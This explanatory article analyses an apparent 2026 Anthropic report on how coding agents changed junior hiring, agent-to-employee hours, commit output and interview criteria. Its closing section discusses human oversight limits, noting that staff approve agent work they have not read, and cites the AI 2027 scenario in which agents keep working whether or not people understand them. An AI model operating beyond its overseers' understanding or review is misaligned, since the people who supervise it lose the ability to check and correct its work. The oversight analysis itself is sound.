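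In January 2026, managers started to talk about needing fewer juniors. The teams that used Claude most had found they could give it more and more of their routine coding and bug-hunting. One employee said the gain for performance engineers, who make code run faster, had changed "basically overnight" who the company was looking for. By April, engineering and research teams had made hiring in the lower pay bands a lower priority. In a survey that month, most managers said AI had led them to look for different skills. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), roughly one in three machine-learning managers also said AI had reduced their hiring, as did one in five software managers.

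About two thirds of the machine-learning managers and four fifths of the software managers did not report cutting back because of AI. At Anthropic, agents seem to have changed whom managers hire more than how many people they hire.

Anthropic may also have hired fewer beginners for reasons unrelated to agents. It was building a lot of infrastructure, which calls for experienced engineers, and it could attract them from Google and Meta. About half its staff had been in the job for less than nine months, so it may also have had few people to train newcomers. But a lack of trainers should have affected the whole company, and the junior share hardly changed outside the technical departments. Juniors still made up 26% of hires and 25% of staff in those other departments in mid-2026, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report.

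The infrastructure explanation is harder to dismiss, since it applies only to technical jobs. Wilmers and colleagues do have some evidence against it, because the number of juniors grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if agents were taking over beginners' tasks.

Anthropic has also kept its administrative staff small by using agents as assistants, automating reviews and outsourcing support tickets. One executive assistant built an agent to manage calendars and sort email, and said the team had moved on from using Claude to help with entry-level administrative work. In the year to April 2026, Anthropic's revenue per employee was two to four times that of Google and Meta when they were five years old, after adjusting for inflation. Part of that difference must come from Anthropic selling expensive subscriptions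 and computing to businesses, so it is weak evidence about how much labour agents save.

### How to count an agent hour

By August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1.

An agent hour is an hour of one agent's running time, so a person with three agents working for an hour logs three agent hours (爱范儿, 2026, *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗*). Wilmers and colleagues count only interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs. They include the time an agent spends generating text and using tools, plus the time of any helper agents it starts, but leave out waits of more than 30 minutes. Agents that run without an employee directing them do not count towards the 6 or the 19, so the total running time of all agents was higher.

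Employee hours were calculated as headcount multiplied by 40 hours a week, not measured. If employees worked 60 hours a week, the ratio of agent hours to employee hours would be 4 to 1. If waits of less than half an hour count as running time, the agent hours also include some idle time.

A six-to-one ratio of agent hours to hours worked means 240 agent hours a week for someone who works 40 hours. A week has 168 hours, so the average employee had the equivalent of one or two agents running day and night. The average researcher had 760 agent hours a week, the equivalent of four to five agents running all the time.

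These ratios compare working time, not results. Cotra roughly estimated that agents had increased the labour available for research at Anthropic about tenfold. If so, 19 agent hours added as much as nine researcher hours, making each agent hour worth a little under half a researcher hour. An agent hour would be worth less if, as Tadepalli argues, extra computing power explains more of Anthropic's progress.

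OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for each workday of its research staff in the same month. Anthropic's figure is six times as high, but its researchers may not delegate six times as much, because the labs may count helper agents and waiting time differently. A single request that starts ten helpers can add ten hours to the total in one hour.

Accounts of the report disagree about when agents first worked more hours than people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, gives March 2026, as the report itself does. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, gives May. Tencent Technology's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) makes clear that the March date covers all agents, including those that run on their own. Interactive agents are only part of that total, so they must have overtaken employees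 in March or later. May could be the date for interactive agents alone, but Bot Mutiny does not explain the date.

### Five times as many commits

Engineers' output rose along with agent hours. The number of commits (saved code changes) per engineer reached 5.1 times its December 2025 level. Salespeople closed more deals, lawyers processed more contracts and accounts staff handled more invoices, though Wilmers and colleagues describe the increase in code as by far the largest. One account executive estimated that Claude had automated about 20% of the routine part of the job, such as drafting emails and updating customer records. Another interviewee used the time saved to hold 30% more customer meetings.

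A year earlier, the gains were smaller. The 132 engineers and researchers whom Anthropic (2025) surveyed in August 2025 said they used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. More than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and people generally kept design decisions and questions of taste for themselves. Changes merged into the codebase per engineer per day had risen by 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. One merged change can contain many commits, so comparing this figure with the one for commits does not show exactly how much the effect grew.

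The company changed in many other ways while commits rose fivefold. To estimate the effect of the agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They used two-way fixed effects, which compares each engineer with the same engineer at other times and removes whatever changed for everyone in a given month.

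Suppose an engineer makes 20 commits a month before adopting agents and 50 afterwards, while engineers without agents go from 20 to 30 over the same months. Ten of the adopter's 30 extra commits would probably have happened anyway, so the method attributes the other 20 to the agents. In the real data, adopters' output rose quickly and by a statistically significant amount.

The comparison removes permanent differences between people, such as skill, and events that affect everybody, such as a company-wide deadline, but not changes that affect one engineer at a particular time. Someone who moves from planning to a large coding project may start using agents that month because there is so much code to write, and the extra commits would look like an effect of the agents. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that adoption was not random. The holdouts may also have been unusual, since colleagues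 all around them were using Claude.

More commits could mean worse code, so the study compares code by agents with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reverted the two kinds at similar rates within 90 days. The design is good because it controls for the author, the time and the type of software. But people only delete faulty code once somebody notices the fault, so a 90-day deletion rate would miss problems in agents' code if people read it less carefully or if the problems take a year to appear.

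Even good additional code may do little for research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, far less than the fivefold rise in commits. Some of the extra code presumably went into products, and some into work that nobody would have bothered to do before. In the 2025 survey, respondents estimated that such work, including dashboards, documentation and small tools, made up 27% of what they did with Claude.

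### Agents that wait for people

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. If people always answered immediately, the same sessions would take about a fifth of the time. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for agents' output.

That does not mean the company loses 80% of what its agents could produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent generates no text, so it probably costs little. Opening more sessions can also increase the share of time agents spend waiting. Suppose an engineer has ten agents and answers each one every ten minutes, and each agent takes two minutes to carry out an instruction. Every agent then waits 80% of the time, even though the engineer works constantly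 and gets far more done than with a single agent.

A more serious limit is how much people can read. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long the average employee would need to read a week's worth of Claude's output, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
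| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

In engineering and research, that is more than six million words per person per week. Nobody needs to read all of it, since automatic tests can check much of the code and a lot of the text is probably agents' working notes. But these employees must be approving work they have mostly not read, so the quality of their supervision depends on how well they choose what to look at.

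Agents give them little help with that choice. One engineer compared the agents to a group of children in which one asks for a juice box as urgently as another asks for help with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to an old finding from automation research that people and machines coordinate badly when the machine lacks information about what the person is trying to do or how busy they are. Some employees have responded by building another layer of agents. One has an agent that sorts the requests from all the other agents, and another gave a team of agents a performance review that covered how they communicated.

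Wilmers and colleagues call this kind of activity meta-work. It includes writing reusable instructions for agents, planning jobs for several agents at once, having one agent review another, and building dashboards to monitor agents. Meta-work grew from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and was highest in infrastructure, at 29%.

Bot Mutiny describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but it is a share of their sessions with Claude. An automatic classifier labeled a sample of 2,000 chats, each from a one-line summary. A doubling is too large to be sampling error with that many chats, but the classifier may have made mistakes, particularly with sessions that mixed managing agents with ordinary work. The measure is a partial version of the time records that Chan and colleagues proposed, and it leaves out everything people do away from Claude,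 such as thinking about a result or discussing it with a colleague.

The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to calendar data. A fast-growing company with more business staff would hold more meetings anyway, but the increase was 16% even among technical employees who manage nobody. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that these employees spend more time on strategy, and that people still want to settle questions of trust and accountability with each other. Working in private has become harder to justify because agents have no access to unrecorded conversations. The report describes such work as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged".

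Managing agents had become a large part of some jobs. In the April 2026 survey, employees answered an open question about how AI had changed their work. Of the answers, 20% described a shift from doing tasks to managing Claudes, and another 27% mentioned greater efficiency.

### What interviewers look for

Anthropic's interviewers record their impressions of each applicant on scorecards. Wilmers and colleagues used a classifier to identify the skills mentioned on the scorecards of several thousand people hired since 2024. For technical jobs, interviewers wrote more about autonomy and judgement, and relatively less about expertise in a particular field. The share of assessments that mentioned skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% for technical jobs, and from about 7% to 28% for other jobs. For non-technical jobs, interviewers also wrote more about understanding customers and commitment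 to the company's mission.

One hiring manager expected models to remain better in some fields than in others, so wanted people who could move between fields. This helps explain why expertise in one field became less valued. Hiring a specialist is risky if the next model might excel in that field, while someone with good judgement can move to work the model still does badly.

The fall in junior hiring could partly explain the change in the scorecards, so the two are not independent evidence. Interviewers would naturally discuss judgement more with a candidate who has 15 years' experience than with a recent graduate. If Anthropic hired fewer graduates for an unrelated reason, autonomy and judgement would appear on more scorecards even if interviewers had not changed their standards. Comparing applicants for jobs at the same level would separate a change in standards from a change in the mix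 of candidates.

Scorecards also don't show whether interviewers can recognise judgement. Hochstein suspects that interviewers try to infer it from the usual coding and system-design interviews, and found no sign in the report that the company had introduced a separate test for it. This matters more as agents take over coding, because coding interviews test a skill that new employees will use less.

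### Current employees and those never hired

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was considering how to treat employees whose work AI took over. The October report describes three measures. Most employees own shares, so they gain if the company succeeds. Anthropic also uses an early warning system to track which jobs are at risk, and it tries to move people into new roles when AI takes over their old ones.

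A small team of writers used to write short pieces of text for Anthropic's products, including the greetings on claude.ai. In spring 2026 they built a system that let agents write the text, then moved on to writing prompts for Claude and tests of its abilities. Such moves have become more common. Among employees with at least a year at the company, the chance of changing department in a given month was 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. AI can't explain the whole increase, because some of them will have moved to fill new departments, as usually happens when a company triples in size.

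Redeployment is also easier at a company that is growing this fast. A writer whose job disappears can take one of the thousands of positions that open each year. If growth stopped while agents continued to improve, Anthropic would have fewer positions to offer the people its early warning system identified as at risk.

None of this helps people who apply for a first job and don't get one. Wilmers and colleagues write, "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with." They want governments to support retraining and incomes as well. Sharing ownership with employees also widens the gap between those who joined in time and those who did not.

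Hiring fewer beginners can also leave a lab short of supervisors later, and Hochstein worries about the same shortage across the industry. One company can avoid it for a while by recruiting experienced people from elsewhere, as Anthropic does, but not every company can do this at once.

The juniors who are hired may also learn less. In the 2025 survey, some employees reported fewer opportunities for mentoring because newcomers took their questions to Claude instead of to colleagues. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as clever in a dangerous way, like something a talented junior might suggest, and said it took experience to see the problem. If beginners no longer get that experience by working with senior colleagues, the company will have to find another way to provide it.

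Employees expect agents to take over much more. On the day the report came out, Anthropic also published a survey comparing 1,334 of its employees with 10,980 US adults (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). The employees thought AI would be able to do 75% of their work in four years, according to 爱范儿. If they are right, a shortage of experienced people may never matter.

### One company, ten days before its prospectus

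Anthropic published only totals and charts, so outsiders cannot reproduce the analysis or check how it defines a "junior". Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that no outside auditor had assessed the work and that it read like the product of a company that wants to sell shares. Anthropic filed its prospectus ten days after the report came out. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian also reported that some AI researchers saw the study as an attempt to raise the company's valuation, and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

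The timing casts more doubt on some findings than on others. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if readers believe that agents work six times as many hours as people and that engineers produce five times as much. Both figures also depend heavily on what the company chose to count. The fall in junior hiring comes from counting employees, which leaves less room for choice. It is also awkward publicity when many people fear for their jobs, though it might appeal to customers who hope to save on salaries. The staffing shares are therefore probably the most reliable part of the report, but their attribution to AI is less certain.

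Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it shortsighted to shift software work to AI while hiring fewer beginners, and thought "bottleneck" a strange way to describe human attention. The word implies that a person who stops to check the agents' work is causing a delay, which is true if the aim is to keep agents running, but checking is part of the work if the aim is safe and useful research. The 80% waiting time could come from overwhelmed employees or careful ones, and the logs do not show which.

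It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other employers. Wilmers and colleagues believe that Anthropic may be a leading indicator for the economy because it has reorganised its work around AI so thoroughly. But one of them, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the overall US labour market (Fortune, 2026). Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University told the Guardian that the market for jobs exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Frank suggested that employers might be reversing their pandemic hiring, or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. These explanations for job losses elsewhere fit Anthropic poorly, since it had only 85 employees at the start of 2023 and has been hiring ever since.

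Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), by three of the same four authors, reports interviews with people at 58 businesses that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. That resembles the pattern for juniors at Anthropic, although total hiring there kept growing. Because all 58 businesses are Anthropic's customers, the sample would miss companies that had tried agents and given up. The interviews make it more plausible that employers adjust to agents by leaving positions unfilled, but they can't show how common this is.

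### Managing agents at Anthropic and at OpenBrain

In *AI 2027*, every researcher at OpenBrain manages a team of AIs by January 2027. Measured by agent hours, Anthropic's researchers had reached that point by August 2026, about five months earlier. The two labs also value similar qualities in their staff. OpenBrain keeps its engineers in March 2027 because managing agents takes research taste, and Anthropic's interviewers increasingly look for judgement and autonomy.

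*AI 2027* describes turmoil in the job market for junior programmers in late 2026, but only outside the lab. The report adds that juniors were also the first to miss out inside Anthropic, which was turning away from them by April of that year. Its experienced engineers were in greater demand than ever, and this happened well before agents could do an experienced engineer's job.

An engineer or researcher at Anthropic would already need more than ten working weeks just to read what their agents write in one week. In the scenario, by April 2027 people need several days to double-check one day of Agent-3's work. The figures aren't equivalent, because checking work doesn't require reading every word, but in both labs people have to trust a lot of work they haven't examined.

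By June 2027, however, OpenBrain's agents have their own managers and keep working whether or not people understand them. Anthropic's agents still have to stop and wait for someone to answer a question or choose the next step. When people at Anthropic fall behind, their agents slow down too. Hiring another person with good judgement therefore lets Anthropic get more out of its agents, but it would make no difference to most of the work at OpenBrain in June.

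A fall in the 80% waiting time could therefore be an early sign that a lab is moving towards OpenBrain's situation. But agents might wait less for any of three reasons: they had learned to make good decisions alone, better tools let people answer faster, or tired employees had begun to approve whatever they were shown. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic could let agents continue without an answer in a random sample of sessions and compare the results with those from sessions where a person answered. If people's answers no longer improved the work, Anthropic's researchers would be close to the position of OpenBrain's staff in June.
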